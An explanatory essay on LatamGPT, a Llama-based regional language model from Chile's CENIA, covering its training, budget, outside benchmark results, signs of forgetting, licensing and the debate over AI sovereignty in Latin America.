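# LatamGPT and the debate over sovereign AI in Latin America

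## What is LatamGPT, and why was it welcomed?

LatamGPT is a large language model for Latin America and the Caribbean. Such models, including the one behind ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text to write, summarise and answer questions. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA), a non-profit with public funding, coordinates the project with universities, libraries, governments and other institutions across the region. Gabriel Boric, then Chile's president, presented the model on 10 February 2026, and the team released it for download on 1 June.

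Supporters welcomed LatamGPT as a step towards AI sovereignty, by which they roughly mean that Latin America should have a say in who builds and governs the AI it relies on and how people use it. The term has no settled definition, and much of the argument over LatamGPT is about how much sovereignty a project like this can deliver.

### From Llama to LatamGPT

A language model processes text as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. It learns by predicting the next token, with each wrong guess leading to small changes in its parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine its output. LatamGPT has 70 billion of them. CENIA built it by further training a base model, one that had already been trained, called Llama 3.1 70B, from the American company Meta. Hugging Face's *LatamGPT*, the project's page on a site where developers share models, lists the release under a name that includes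 the base model's, Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0.

Two stages of training followed, according to the official latam-gpt model card on Hugging Face. The first was continued pre-training, in which the model kept learning to predict the next token, now using LatamGPT Corpus 1.0. This corpus has about 297 billion tokens, with material from 20 countries on subjects from gastronomy and mythology to politics and medicine. This stage changes the model's existing weights rather than adding a separate store of regional facts. The team then used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example instructions and answers, so that it could follow requests and hold a conversation in Spanish, Portuguese and English.

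Florez (2026), in *Latam GPT*, the slides of a talk in Lima, split the continued pre-training into about 240 billion tokens of general text and then 60 billion of higher-quality text and question-and-answer material. Omar Florez led the pre-training team, and the slides make plain why adapting a model was attractive. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at six operations per parameter per token. For 70 billion parameters and a round 300 billion tokens, that comes to 1.26 × 10²³ operations. Training a model of the same size from nothing, on a modest 2 trillion tokens, would take 8.4 × 10²³, nearly seven times as much. On 128 of Nvidia's H200 chips Florez reckoned 6 days for the one and 39 for the other. (Those times assume chips running at their full advertised speed, which real training runs don't reach, but the ratio holds.)

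The saving leaves the project with less influence over the result. Meta had already trained Llama on about 15.6 trillion tokens, by Florez's figure, so the regional corpus adds about one token for every fifty that Meta selected. Florez's plan also had a third stage, in which a model learns from choices that people or programs make between answers, but the model card for version 1.0 describes only the first two stages.

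The reported number of participating institutions varies by source and date. Marca Chile's *Latin America now has its first artificial intelligence model* (2026), the Chilean government's account of the launch, lists more than 30 institutions and 60 AI specialists. A launch report by the Chilean outlet TVR lists 65 formal alliances, 15 countries and more than 100 collaborators, many of them volunteers. The model card reports more than 75 institutions. Some of these figures probably count agreements, while others count active members. Sources cite both 15 and 20 countries because 15 take part in the project, while the texts come from 20.

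LatamGPT is an open-weights model, which means that anyone can download its parameters. Open weights do not always come with the training data or an open-source licence, and LatamGPT's are released under Meta's own licence for Llama 3.1. Someone who downloads the weights may not be able to run them, because they alone take up about 140 gigabytes of graphics memory, and the team recommends several high-memory chips.

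That is one reason the release is of little direct use to the general public. *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* (Rivero, 2026) describes it as infrastructure that developers, companies and governments can adapt, not a public chatbot. *What is Latam-GPT* (de Santos, 2026) makes the same point but misleadingly calls the model a large database, though a model generates text and does not look up stored records. The Chilean firm Digevo was among the first companies to plan a product. It wants customer-service bots for airlines and retailers that can handle local slang.

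### A launch that slipped

Work on LatamGPT began in January 2023, according to EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter drawing on Reuters. The public heard about the project mostly through changing launch dates. In February 2025, *Chile Launches Latam GPT in 2025, Matching ChatGPT 3.5 Power* (Valverde, 2025) reported that the launch was set for June. EnterpriseAM later gave September as the date, and by August the team was telling the American radio programme The World to expect a first version in late 2025 (*An AI that speaks the languages of Latin America*).

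The design also changed during development. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*, a commentary from November 2025, put the model's size at around 50 billion parameters. That figure is now out of date, though readers still come across it.

The presentation finally took place in February in the studios of Chile's public broadcaster, with a reading of a Gabriela Mistral poem. Developers had to wait almost four more months for the weights. In *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*, vgaraujov complained that the weights came without any benchmark scores, with the technical report still to follow.

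### The supporters' case

Boric defended LatamGPT in terms of identity. In Rivero's account, he conceded to the launch audience that a language generator might look like a matter for nerds, then said, "Here we're defending our identity and our right to exist." His argument was also geopolitical. According to an agency report of the speech in La Nación's *Chile*, he moved from Washington's revival of the Monroe Doctrine to Bad Bunny's Super Bowl concert, then argued that cultural self-assertion also needs expression in language, which AI now shapes whether people like it or not. He concluded that Latin America had to take part. "We're at the table — we're not on the menu," the news agency AFP quoted him as saying in Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT* (2026). As an example, he said that existing models have plenty to offer on the siege of Calais but very little on the siege of Chillán, a key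 episode in Chile's war of independence.

Álvaro Soto, CENIA's director, made a more practical and in some ways stronger argument. In a Wired interview that Rivero quotes, he asked readers to imagine modernising Latin American schools with today's large models. If you ask one for an example, he said, "it will probably talk about George Washington." He argued that foreign companies have their own priorities and that the region can't wait for them to address its needs. Soto also wanted a model for scientists to work on. Latin American academics have few chances to study the inner workings of a large model, which he compared to studying magnetic resonance imaging without a scanner. This second argument holds even if LatamGPT doesn't outperform other models, because researchers could still use a middling model to see how continued pre-training succeeds or fails. However, they could also do much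 of that with Llama itself, whose weights are also open.

CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, provided most of the early outside funding. Marcelo Faccina, the bank's specialist in digital development, told the launch audience that the aim was to develop Latin America's own capacities and end its technological dependence, TVR reported. Access Partnership's *Launch of the First Open Large Language Model for Latin America* (2026) describes the same idea as a move from mainly consuming such models to also building and shaping them. Florez made the case in economic terms, arguing in slides that if AI does most knowledge work by 2030, the owners of the models will take the productivity gains and everyone else will pay rent.

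None of these people promised a rival to OpenAI or Google. At the launch, Soto presented LatamGPT as an open platform for solutions that suit local conditions and said its purpose was not to compete with the large global models. Alexandra García, a project specialist at CENIA, had also said this in 2025. The fair question for supporters is therefore whether the region needs its own model for its own purposes, which is an easier standard to meet than matching the frontier models, the most capable general systems of the day.

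The call for such a model also came from outside the project. In *Latin America off the AI map*, an opinion article on the regional site Latinoamérica21, a philosopher who works on the ethics of technology argues that English-language training data carries "algorithmic colonialism" into the way Spanish speakers write and think. The article says the region has a moral duty to build local datasets and a model in Spanish. It wrongly claims that ChatGPT's Spanish answers are automatic translations from English, when language models generate Spanish directly. However, habits learned mostly from English text can show up in answers in other languages. For example, researchers have found that some models describe a wedding dress as white when asked about one in Chinese, although the traditional Chinese color is red.

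### Do existing models serve the region badly?

Much of the supporters' evidence was anecdotal. García once asked a chatbot how Chileans eat sopaipillas, fried discs of pumpkin dough usually served with mustard, chilli sauce or syrup, and got a recipe for fried bread with honey. AFP noted that ChatGPT depicted a typical Chilean man in a poncho with the Andes behind him. García's example was already a few years old in 2025, and models have changed a great deal since.

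Supporters also cite the small share of Spanish and Portuguese in the data used to train large models, but their estimates vary. Rivero puts the two languages at 2–3% combined. According to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure para el desarrollo de Latam* (2026), the project's promoters put Spanish at about 4% and Portuguese at about 2%, or roughly 6% combined. The Latinoamérica21 article also gives a figure of 6%, but for Spanish content as a share of the web, compared with 49% for English. None of the three sources links its figure to a particular model or dataset, so the estimated range for both languages in training data is 2–6%, of uncertain origin.

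Even two per cent of Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens would be about 312 billion, slightly more than the whole LatamGPT corpus. So if existing models know too little about Latin America, a shortage of Spanish text is unlikely to be the full explanation. Florez offers a better one, based on how often words appear. Under Zipf's law, a few words make up most of any large body of text, and most of the others are rare. Latin American names, dishes and dialect words are among the rare ones, and they appear too seldom in the training data for a model to learn much about them unless someone deliberately gives them more weight.

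Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026) tested the premise in *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*. They started from Wikipedia categories such as "Cultura de Chile" and followed the links downward, while a sociologist removed irrelevant branches. That left 154,000 articles. A classifier trained on 500 hand-labelled examples then picked out the culturally relevant ones, and a language model wrote a multiple-choice question from each. One question is about which Mexican state has the memela as a traditional dish, and another is about the role of the machi, a healer, among the Mapuche. The resulting dataset, LatamQA, covers 20 countries and has over 26,000 questions according to the abstract, but 23,499 according to the body of the paper. The researchers asked the questions in Spanish or Portuguese and again in machine-translated English, and built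 a similar set about Spain for comparison.

Accuracy in the local language, in per cent, for six of the models that Karmim and colleagues tested:

| Model | Brazil | Spanish-speaking Latin America | Spain | Spain's lead over Spanish-speaking Latin America (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.9 | 69.2 | 76.0 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 65.1 | 68.8 | 79.1 | 10.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.0 | 81.5 | 88.0 | 6.5 |
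| Kimi K2 Thinking | 69.6 | 71.6 | 81.0 | 9.4 |
| Mistral Large | 84.3 | 85.4 | 87.6 | 2.2 |
| PatagonIA | 81.5 | 82.0 | 86.9 | 4.9 |

Every model did better on questions about Spain than on questions about Spanish-speaking Latin America. Since the language is the same, this is decent evidence that LatamGPT's supporters have identified a real problem, and that it has more to do with knowledge of culture than with Spanish. However, the two sets of questions are not matched for difficulty, so some of the gap may come from easier questions about Spain. The models also answered the Latin American questions more accurately in Spanish than in English, which counts against the idea that they process questions in English and translate.

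This gap doesn't by itself show that the region needs its own model. Spain's lead shrinks from 5.8 points in Mistral's small model to 3.2 in the medium one and 2.2 in the large one, so larger general models may close much of the gap without regional training. PatagonIA, which specialises in Chilean Spanish, scored about the same as GPT-4.1 mini and below Mistral's medium model. But the test can also understate the need for a regional model, because its questions come from Wikipedia, which is standard training material. They probably raise every model's score, and they can't show what models miss in the library holdings and parliamentary records that LatamGPT's corpus was meant to add. LatamGPT's own row in the results is blank, with a note that scores will follow. Two of the researchers have posts at CENIA, which will be relevant when those scores appear.

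The other large study, *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, November 2026), looks at news. It turned each of 1,901 events from nine countries in April and May 2025 into a question, and sent the questions to three search engines and four AI models with web search. It varied the language of the question and the apparent location of the user, for 49,207 requests in all, and recorded where the news sources came from.

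When someone asked in the local language from inside the country, only 41.3% of the news that search engines returned was domestic. The share was lower for the AI models, by between 3.6 percentage points (GPT-4o mini) and 11.6 (Perplexity's Sonar), though GPT-4o mini's shortfall was not statistically significant when compared with Google alone. The researchers also measured variety by how often the same outlets recurred across answers, and the results were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. In English, the AI models mostly drew on a narrower set of outlets than the search engines did. In the local language, the result varied by model, and Grok drew on a wider set.

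Kerche and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct, and an assistant that relies on a foreign newspaper may still answer a question about a Peruvian election correctly. They also tested older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024. The main difficulty for LatamGPT's supporters is that the researchers found the problem to be largely outside the model. Domestic coverage was better in countries with more registered websites, and AI assistants often get their results through the search engines' own interfaces. A regional model that used the same search engines would start from the same skewed results. The researchers warn that better multilingual ability may not fix this by default, and they ask developers to monitor and adjust how their systems choose sources.

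Ulises Mejías, a researcher at the State University of New York who studies data colonialism, told The World that regional projects risk unintentionally erasing communities with little presence in the media or academia. Speakers of Indigenous languages are the obvious example. Version 1.0 officially supports only Spanish, Portuguese and English, though the developers hope to add more material in Indigenous languages over time.

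## Can a model made on a small budget hold its own?

CENIA reportedly had about $550,000 to make LatamGPT. Rivero puts CENIA's contribution at roughly $300,000 and CAF's at $250,000. Entrepreneur en Español's *Latam GPT* (2025) gave the same total a year before the launch, so it is probably the starting budget, not the final cost. The total excludes the supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile, which cost close to $5 million according to Euronews' *What is Latam GPT, Latin America's Spanish and Portuguese AI model* (2026) and $10 million according to Rivero. That machine came too late for the first version, which the team developed on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft has since promised another $250,000 in cloud credits, TeleSemana reported.

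Computing was probably the largest cost. Florez estimated the continued pre-training at about $360,000, or two-thirds of the budget. That seems too high for the six days on 128 chips given in the same slides, which would be about 18,000 chip-hours at nearly $20 each, far above normal rental prices. Florez presumably allowed for chips running well below their advertised speed. If the estimate is about right, some $190,000 remained for staff, data preparation, fine-tuning and testing. That is very little for a project with dozens of specialists, so partner institutions and volunteers must have donated much of the work.

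Rivero contrasts the budget with the billions that American and Chinese companies invest in AI. One billion dollars would pay for about 1,800 LatamGPTs. Alejandro Barros, who teaches industrial engineering at the University of Chile, told AFP that such a budget gave the model "no chance" against the major ones. Training even a small model from scratch costs more than LatamGPT's budget. *La Leaderboard* (2025), a ranking of models for Spanish and other languages of Spain and Latin America, lists 1.46 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in its family. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would cost nearly $3 million.

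### What two per cent more training can do

The rule of six operations per parameter per token also allows a comparison with Meta's original training, taking Llama's training data as about 15 trillion tokens:

- LatamGPT's continued pre-training: 6 × 70 billion × 297 billion ≈ 1.25 × 10²³ operations
- Llama 3.1 70B's pre-training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The regional stage therefore added about 2% to the computation already used to train the model. Meta had paid for that earlier training, in which the model learned most of its grammar, arithmetic, programming and general knowledge. The model card on Hugging Face describes LatamGPT as inheriting Llama's general capabilities.

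Training an existing model further is good value, and CENIA could do it again with a newer base model for a similar price. But this approach ties LatamGPT to a model from 2024. In *Local Knowledge at a Price*, a blog post on the release, vgaraujov argues that the base model limits how good a project like this can get. However good the regional data is, a small amount of extra training is unlikely to make up for two years of progress in how companies train models.

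The extra 2% can still strongly affect how the model behaves because it comes last. It can teach the model new facts but also damage old skills.

### The first outside tests

In the model card, CENIA promised a technical report "soon". As of early December 2026, it does not seem to have published one, or any official scores for the released model. The most detailed results come from Vladimir Araujo, the language-model researcher who wrote those two posts and tested the model in June 2026.

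Araujo compared LatamGPT with three other models. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct is Meta's own fine-tuned version of the base model that CENIA started from. Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B are less than half LatamGPT's size and about two years newer than its base model.

CENIA made the two tests that cover Latin American culture. It generated the questions for CHOCLO from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, and they are on subjects such as food, wildlife, geography and public figures. It built Trueque from conversations on Copuchat, a public chat service it ran for six months, after cleaning and filtering what users had contributed. Florez counted 2,000 questions and answers, and Araujo had a trial version with 500 of them.

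The other tests measure general ability in Spanish. MMLU-ProX has questions on academic subjects that call for reasoning, MGSM has school mathematics problems, EQ-Bench is about emotions, and HeadQA draws on medical exams. (Araujo chose these because Spanish has no widely agreed set of tests, though *La Leaderboard* was an attempt at one.)

Araujo's scores, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Test | Questions | LatamGPT | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
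|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO | 104,847 | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque | 500 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX | 11,759 | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM | 250 | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| EQ-Bench | 168 | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
| HeadQA | 2,742 | 51.2 | 50.4 | 21.0 | 52.0 |

LatamGPT came first on CHOCLO, 8.2 points ahead of Gemma, and most of that lead is more likely due to its size than to its regional corpus. A model with 70 billion parameters has more room for rare facts than one with 31 billion. Araujo credits the corpus, on the view that the newer models were never trained on the facts in question and cannot make up for that by reasoning. But Llama was not trained on the regional corpus either, and it beat Gemma by 6.3 points, finishing only 1.9 behind LatamGPT.

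The 1.9-point gap is the best available measure of how much regional knowledge CENIA's training added to the model. With more than 100,000 questions, chance in the choice of questions can't explain the gap, but there are other reasons for caution. Araujo had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. Using the same judge for all four models makes the comparison reasonably fair, but a judge can still favour a certain style of answer. LatamGPT's training also included question-and-answer material. There is no evidence that this material contained CHOCLO's own questions, but practice on similar ones might have added a point or two.

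CHOCLO also sorts its questions by difficulty. LatamGPT led Llama by 2.7 points on the easy questions and 1.3 on the hard ones, the reverse of what one would expect if the corpus had mainly supplied obscure facts. Relative to Llama's scores, however, the gain is about 5% at every level.

The Trueque result is worse for LatamGPT than Araujo's description of it as "mixed" suggests. Gemma, a general model less than half LatamGPT's size, beat it by 12.8 points. With only 500 questions, the difference between two models has a margin of error of about six points either way, so Gemma's lead is unlikely to be chance, while LatamGPT's 2.6-point lead over Llama could easily be. Trueque is also arguably closer to real use, because its questions came from people in the region.

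Araujo ran almost every test only once and included no frontier models. Gemma and Qwen ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, so their results in mathematics and academic subjects probably understate what they can do. Araujo wrote a 2021 paper with Álvaro Soto, now CENIA's director, and describes the post on the model's costs as friendly criticism from someone who knows part of the team, so hostility probably doesn't explain the low general scores. If anything, these ties are a reason to scrutinize the generous reading of CHOCLO more closely.

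### Did LatamGPT forget what Llama had learned?

LatamGPT scored almost 16 points below Llama 3.1 Instruct on MMLU-ProX and ten points lower in school mathematics. Araujo mainly suspects catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains further on new material. Each step of continued pre-training adjusts the weights to predict the new text better. If that text contains little algebra, the process doesn't penalise adjustments that make the model worse at algebra, and the damage can build up over billions of tokens.

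In *Local Knowledge at a Price*, Araujo attributes the whole gap to continued pre-training and loosely calls the Llama model in the table LatamGPT's "base". The actual base is the plain Llama 3.1 70B, which Araujo did not test. The table uses the Instruct version, which Meta made from the plain model with supervised fine-tuning and human feedback, according to Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*. LatamGPT differs from the Instruct version in its fine-tuning as well as its continued pre-training, so weaker fine-tuning at CENIA could account for some of the gap.

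Araujo is more careful in the other post, calling forgetting a hypothesis and giving one argument for it. On the original MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, Meta's fine-tuning raised Llama's score from 79.3 to 83.6. If fine-tuning normally helps a little, a large drop probably comes from the stage before it. This is reasonable, but it assumes CENIA's fine-tuning was about as good as Meta's, which is a lot to expect of a team with this budget.

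The test format may also explain part of the gap. HeadQA, where LatamGPT kept up with Llama, is multiple-choice, and Araujo's testing software normally scores it by checking which option the model gives the highest probability. On the three tests where LatamGPT fell behind, the model has to write out an answer in a form the software can extract. A model that reaches the right answer but words it oddly, or fails to stop, loses marks. One user reported that LatamGPT got stuck repeating the word "assistant". But HeadQA is weak evidence, because Gemma's score of 21 is below chance and almost certainly a scoring error.

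The strongest evidence for forgetting comes from the LatamGPT team. In a part of the talk on what could go wrong, Florez reported that accuracy on MMLU had dropped from 73% to 63%, so forgetting occurred in at least one of the team's training runs. The slides then give two remedies. One is a lower learning rate, which makes each change to the weights smaller. The other is "STEM memory replay", which, judging by its name, means bringing science and mathematics material back into the training. Both involve a compromise, since a model that changes less also learns less about Latin America.

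Researchers don't yet know how much forgetting remains in the released model. They could find out by giving the same tests to the original Llama, the version saved after continued pre-training but before fine-tuning, and the finished model. A drop between the first two would come from continued pre-training, and a drop between the last two would come from fine-tuning. In July, however, LatamGPT's Hugging Face page offered only the finished model and a small text classifier.

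### How other teams limited the damage

A common defence against forgetting is replay, which includes text resembling the model's original training data in each batch. Changes that harm the model's old skills also raise its error on this text, so training counteracts them. Finland's Poro 2, another adaptation of Llama 3.1 70B, combined Finnish text with English, code and mathematics for this reason. Its developers also published intermediate versions, including one intended mainly for research into the effects of different kinds of later training, according to the *Poro 2 70B SFT Model Card*.

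Replay works best with the original training data. AMALIA's developers had that data because they built their European Portuguese model from EuroLLM, a European model whose training mixture was available to them. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) describes how they reused 40 billion tokens of that mixture and added other material. Meta hasn't released Llama's training data, so CENIA could only approximate it.

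Basque researchers at the HiTZ research centre have reported much larger gains from the same Llama family. Their model, Latxa, is Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with further training in Basque. According to HiTZ's *Latxa Llama 3.1 70B Instruct v2*, it beats the original by a large margin on standard Basque tests and came third, behind Claude and GPT-4, in a public contest where people compared models' answers. *Latxa Llama 3.1 70B Instruct v2 FP8*, the Hugging Face page for a compressed variant, lists the Basque corpus at 4.2 billion tokens, about one-seventieth the size of LatamGPT's.

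Latxa's success doesn't mean that CENIA did a poor job. Llama's original training data included plenty of Spanish but very little Basque, so a small corpus could improve its Basque a great deal. HiTZ also started from the Instruct version, which let it build on Meta's fine-tuning, whereas CENIA did its own.

An earlier Basque experiment is a closer match because it tested local and general knowledge separately. *BertaQA* (2024) contains 4,756 trivia questions, some about Basque culture and others about the wider world. Further training on Basque data raised Llama 2 70B's score by 13.5 points on the local questions and lowered it by 4.1 on the global ones. So some loss of general ability is normal, but it can be much smaller than the gain. In Araujo's results the loss was much larger than the gain, with about two points gained on CHOCLO and 16 lost on MMLU-ProX. The tests are too different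 for an exact comparison, and Llama 2 probably had more left to learn.

### Could large companies do the same for less?

Rivero argues that any advantage LatamGPT has may not last, because companies such as OpenAI and Google could adapt their own models to the region at little extra cost. LatamGPT's budget of half a million dollars supports the argument, since that is a trivial sum for such companies. They may not even need to make a special effort, since Gemma's result on Trueque suggests that general models can get better at answering Latin American questions without a regional project.

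The evidence is similar in Brazil, where the company Maritaca AI makes the Sabiá models. *Prosa* (2026) tested models on real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. Sabiá-4 scored 70.2, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini (67.7) and older GPT-4o (55.0), but far behind its newer GPT-5.2 (88.6). Qwen3-235B, an open-weights model from China, scored 80.1. Sabiá-4 itself was the judge, but two other judges ranked the models in the same order. The test measures conversation quality more than local knowledge, where a regional model could still have an edge.

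Supporters can reply that companies won't always do what they could do cheaply. Rivero also notes that commercial providers may neglect uses that bring little profit, such as preserving Indigenous languages, addressing regional farming problems or building tools for local government. Soto's complaint that Latin America can't wait for foreign companies to ask what it needs rests on the same idea. This is a good argument for public funding, but LatamGPT has done little to test it so far. Version 1.0 does not officially support any Indigenous language, and Araujo's tests were all in Spanish.

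Public funders could also serve these small markets without retraining a model. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of texts for passages related to a question and gives the model both the question and the passages. In *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*, Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière (2026) tried this on 5,848 of the LatamQA questions with a version of Qwen2.5 that has only 3 billion parameters. Its accuracy rose from 60.2% to 93.4% with no change to its weights, and so no risk of it forgetting what it had learned in training.

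That result is flattering because the collection included the Wikipedia articles that the questions came from. Poulenard and colleagues also point out that Wikipedia under-represents oral traditions and crafts, and retrieval can't find what nobody has written down. But where good texts exist, a small model with retrieval may serve a school or a town hall better than a 70-billion-parameter model without it, and it would be far cheaper to run.

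## Does LatamGPT make Latin America less dependent?

Brookings treats AI as sovereign when a country or region controls it enough to keep it in line with local interests, laws, culture and security needs. On a strict reading, control means owning every layer of the technology, from the chips to the applications. Switzerland does not meet that strict standard, because it trained its own model on chips from Nvidia, an American company that relies on a Taiwanese manufacturer. La Nación's opinion article *Una inteligencia artificial que hable nuestro idioma* (2025) nevertheless credits the country with "total sovereignty" for training that model.

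A more modest idea is "strategic interdependence", which Levy Daniel (2026), in *What Does AI Sovereignty Mean for Latin America?*, describes as a state's ability to make deliberate decisions about how it integrates, governs and uses AI. A government can own some layers, share others with allies and rent the rest, as long as it has a reason for each choice. The Inter-American Development Bank's guide *Modelo de referencia para políticas de IA en el sector público* similarly treats technological sovereignty as a balance between independence and alliances.

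LatamGPT clearly fails the strict test. It may pass the modest one, depending on whether the region chose its suppliers knowingly and what it would lose if one of them withdrew.

### Who controls each layer

The region has the least control over the chips. Florez lists Nvidia's H200 as the training chip, and no one in Latin America makes a comparable one. Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, said in October 2026 that the government was looking for a way into the semiconductor industry, given the country's minerals and mining tradition. She admitted that "we should have started earlier" (TeleSemana, 2026).

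CENIA rents its cloud computing. Inside Telecom's *LatAm GPT Brings AI Portuguese, Spanish to Latin America* reported that the model would initially operate on Amazon Web Services, but by October it was running on Microsoft's Azure, according to TeleSemana (2026). Manuel Reyes, an engineering academic at Chile's Andrés Bello University, argued in La Tercera that the model still depends on outside infrastructure, even if it speaks the region's language. He is right, but this dependence is fairly loose, because a trained model is a set of files. CENIA can move those files to another provider, which a ChatGPT customer can't do with OpenAI's model.

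Meta made the main decisions about the base model, including its architecture and its tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens. Brookings warns that an adapted model inherits these choices along with any cultural bias. A tokeniser designed mainly around English may split Spanish words, and especially Quechua words, into awkward fragments. Further training on regional text can help a model process the fragments, but it doesn't change how the tokeniser splits words.

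The region has more secure control over the skills needed to train models. Florez describes how to spread a 70-billion-parameter model across many chips and how to balance new knowledge against forgetting. People who only rent access to a model never have to learn these skills. Those who do learn them may take them elsewhere. Brookings points out that most countries lose their best AI researchers to better-paid jobs in richer countries.

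CENIA and its partners assembled the corpus, though who may use it is disputed. Gabriela Arriagada, the head of the project's ethics team, said in a WINK News report on the launch that they also added synthetic data, or program-generated text, for subjects with too little material. If a foreign model generated that text, the corpus will also contain some of that model's patterns.

The applications are at the top, and anyone in the region can build them. CENIA is to offer LatamGPT to education ministries under an agreement with UNESCO, according to fundsforNGOs (2026). Brookings reports that several Chilean municipalities were testing it in late 2025 as a way to reduce school dropout and improve health services, but gives no results. A ministry gains more independence by running the model on its own servers, where it can keep pupils' data in the country and use the same version for as long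 as it likes. It has less control over both if it uses an American cloud.

### Is LatamGPT open source?

Many people call LatamGPT open source, including Rivero and Linna (2026) in *Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT*, a news item on a European Commission portal. The term has a fairly settled meaning in software. The standard definition, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, requires that a licence let anyone use the work for any purpose.

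Meta's licence, which also covers LatamGPT, doesn't meet that standard. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 70B* describes it as "a custom commercial license". Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released Llama 3.1 need separate permission, and the licence prohibits certain uses for everyone. Anyone who publishes a model derived from Llama must also start its name with "Llama" and display the words "Built with Llama". This is why the name of LatamGPT's release starts with "Llama" and its model card on Hugging Face displays "Built with Llama".

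The accurate term is therefore "open weights", not "open source". The difference is small for a school or a start-up, because commercial use is free and no Latin American company comes near the 700-million threshold. Meta can end the licence only if the user breaks its terms. According to Microsoft, developers can adapt Llama to languages that Meta doesn't support, provided they follow the licence and the use policy. A team could add Quechua without asking Meta, but it would have to accept rules that Meta wrote alone. CENIA could avoid those rules next time by starting from a model with an open-source licence.

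### What the launch left out

Levy Daniel objects less to these dependencies than to how little the public heard about them. The FAQ on the project's website mentions Llama and Amazon, but speakers at the launch barely brought them up, and team members have not explained their role clearly in interviews. Nobody at the launch mentioned that Copuchat, the team's public chatbot for gathering data, ran on OpenAI's service. Levy Daniel accepts that there may be nothing wrong with these dependencies, since training from scratch is expensive, but considers it misleading to say so little about them in a project presented as a milestone for sovereignty.

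The criticism of how the team presented Llama is well founded. The project's Hugging Face profile describes "a large language model built entirely in the region" and the first foundation model "created completely within Latin America". Both statements are wrong, and the model card on the same site contradicts them. The complaint about Amazon is weaker, because the public could at least see that the company was involved. Access Partnership names it among those that presented the model, and TVR lists it among the backers.

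Copuchat relied on OpenAI, but the finished LatamGPT model can run without it. Still, for six months, people in Latin America who wanted to help build a regional alternative sent their questions through an American company. Levy Daniel says Copuchat's purpose was to collect training data, while Florez mentions only its use for the Trueque test. If OpenAI's answers were also used in training, LatamGPT would have learned partly from the kind of model it was supposed to correct.

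### Does the region remain a consumer?

Levy Daniel's other main argument is that if LatamGPT can't compete with frontier models, people will choose those models, and Latin America will still be a consumer of foreign AI. CENIA has never promised that LatamGPT would compete with frontier models, and its chief executive, Rodrigo Durán, defended that position again in an interview with Bove (2026) in *Inteligencia artificial*.

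Rivero thinks LatamGPT should be judged by what it adds to "a region that remains purely a consumer" of technology from elsewhere, not by comparison with the dominant models. Rivero credits the project with research networks across 15 countries and practical training for hundreds of technologists and data scientists.

Levy Daniel is probably right about what most people will use, and the test results so far give them little reason to switch. But a region can buy most of its AI abroad and still gain from having people who know how to train a model. Rivero shows that LatamGPT can be worthwhile without winning users, yet compares it only with building nothing. The project's backers could have spent the same money on better tests, shared data or tools that search local documents, and Brazilian companies were already training models. To show that LatamGPT was a good choice, Rivero would need to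 compare it with those alternatives.

LACIGF's *Inteligencia artificial local y contextual, alternativas para economías digitales sostenibles* (2025) records a similar disagreement in a session at the regional internet governance forum in Córdoba, Argentina, three months before the launch. Jamila Venturini of the digital-rights group Derechos Digitales said the region buys AI from a few northern companies while supplying them with data, energy, raw materials and badly paid workers to train their models. Paola Ricaurte, a researcher at Tecnológico de Monterrey who coordinates a feminist AI network, warned that rapid adoption without local development would turn Latin Americans into "clients", dependent on the companies and on the governments behind them.

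Germán López Ardila, from Colombia's technology industry chamber, replied in effect that no other country would build as many data centres as the United States or China. He said the region should cooperate and make good use of existing cloud services. Ricaurte wanted much more public investment, and cited studies that call for spending at least 6% of GDP on infrastructure. By comparison, Brazil spends 1.19% of GDP on research and development, the highest share in the region, according to TeleSemana.

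Neither speaker was judging LatamGPT, but it would partly meet Ricaurte's standard. People in the region developed it, but she also wanted women and marginalised communities to have a leading role in design and governance. EDIA, a much smaller project presented at the session, came closer to that. Emilia Echeveste of Fundación Vía Libre, an Argentine digital-rights group, described it as an open-source tool for finding stereotypes in language models. More than 300 secondary-school teachers had trained with it and built a local dataset. She said it runs on a university server in San Francisco, a town in the Argentine province of Córdoba.

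### Who will pay for the next version?

A language model loses value if nobody updates it, so the region's independence depends partly on whether the money lasts. José Antonio Kast succeeded Boric as president on 11 March 2026, a month after the launch. The project survived the change. Its weights came out in June, and Kast's science minister, Lincolao, spoke at a CENIA event in October. That suggests at least some goodwill, but the project also needs money for computing. In May, Levy Daniel noted that CENIA had published nothing about future funding or about how it would keep its many volunteers.

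Rivero compares the project with a fibre-optic network that UNASUR, a union of South American states, announced in 2009 to reduce the region's reliance on internet routes through the United States. Governments disagreed, money ran short, and UNASUR collapsed in 2019 without having built the network. The comparison is a fair warning about regional politics, but it overstates what would be lost if the alliance behind LatamGPT broke up. An unfinished cable network carries no traffic, whereas developers could keep using LatamGPT's weights, although the model would age and no one would replace it.

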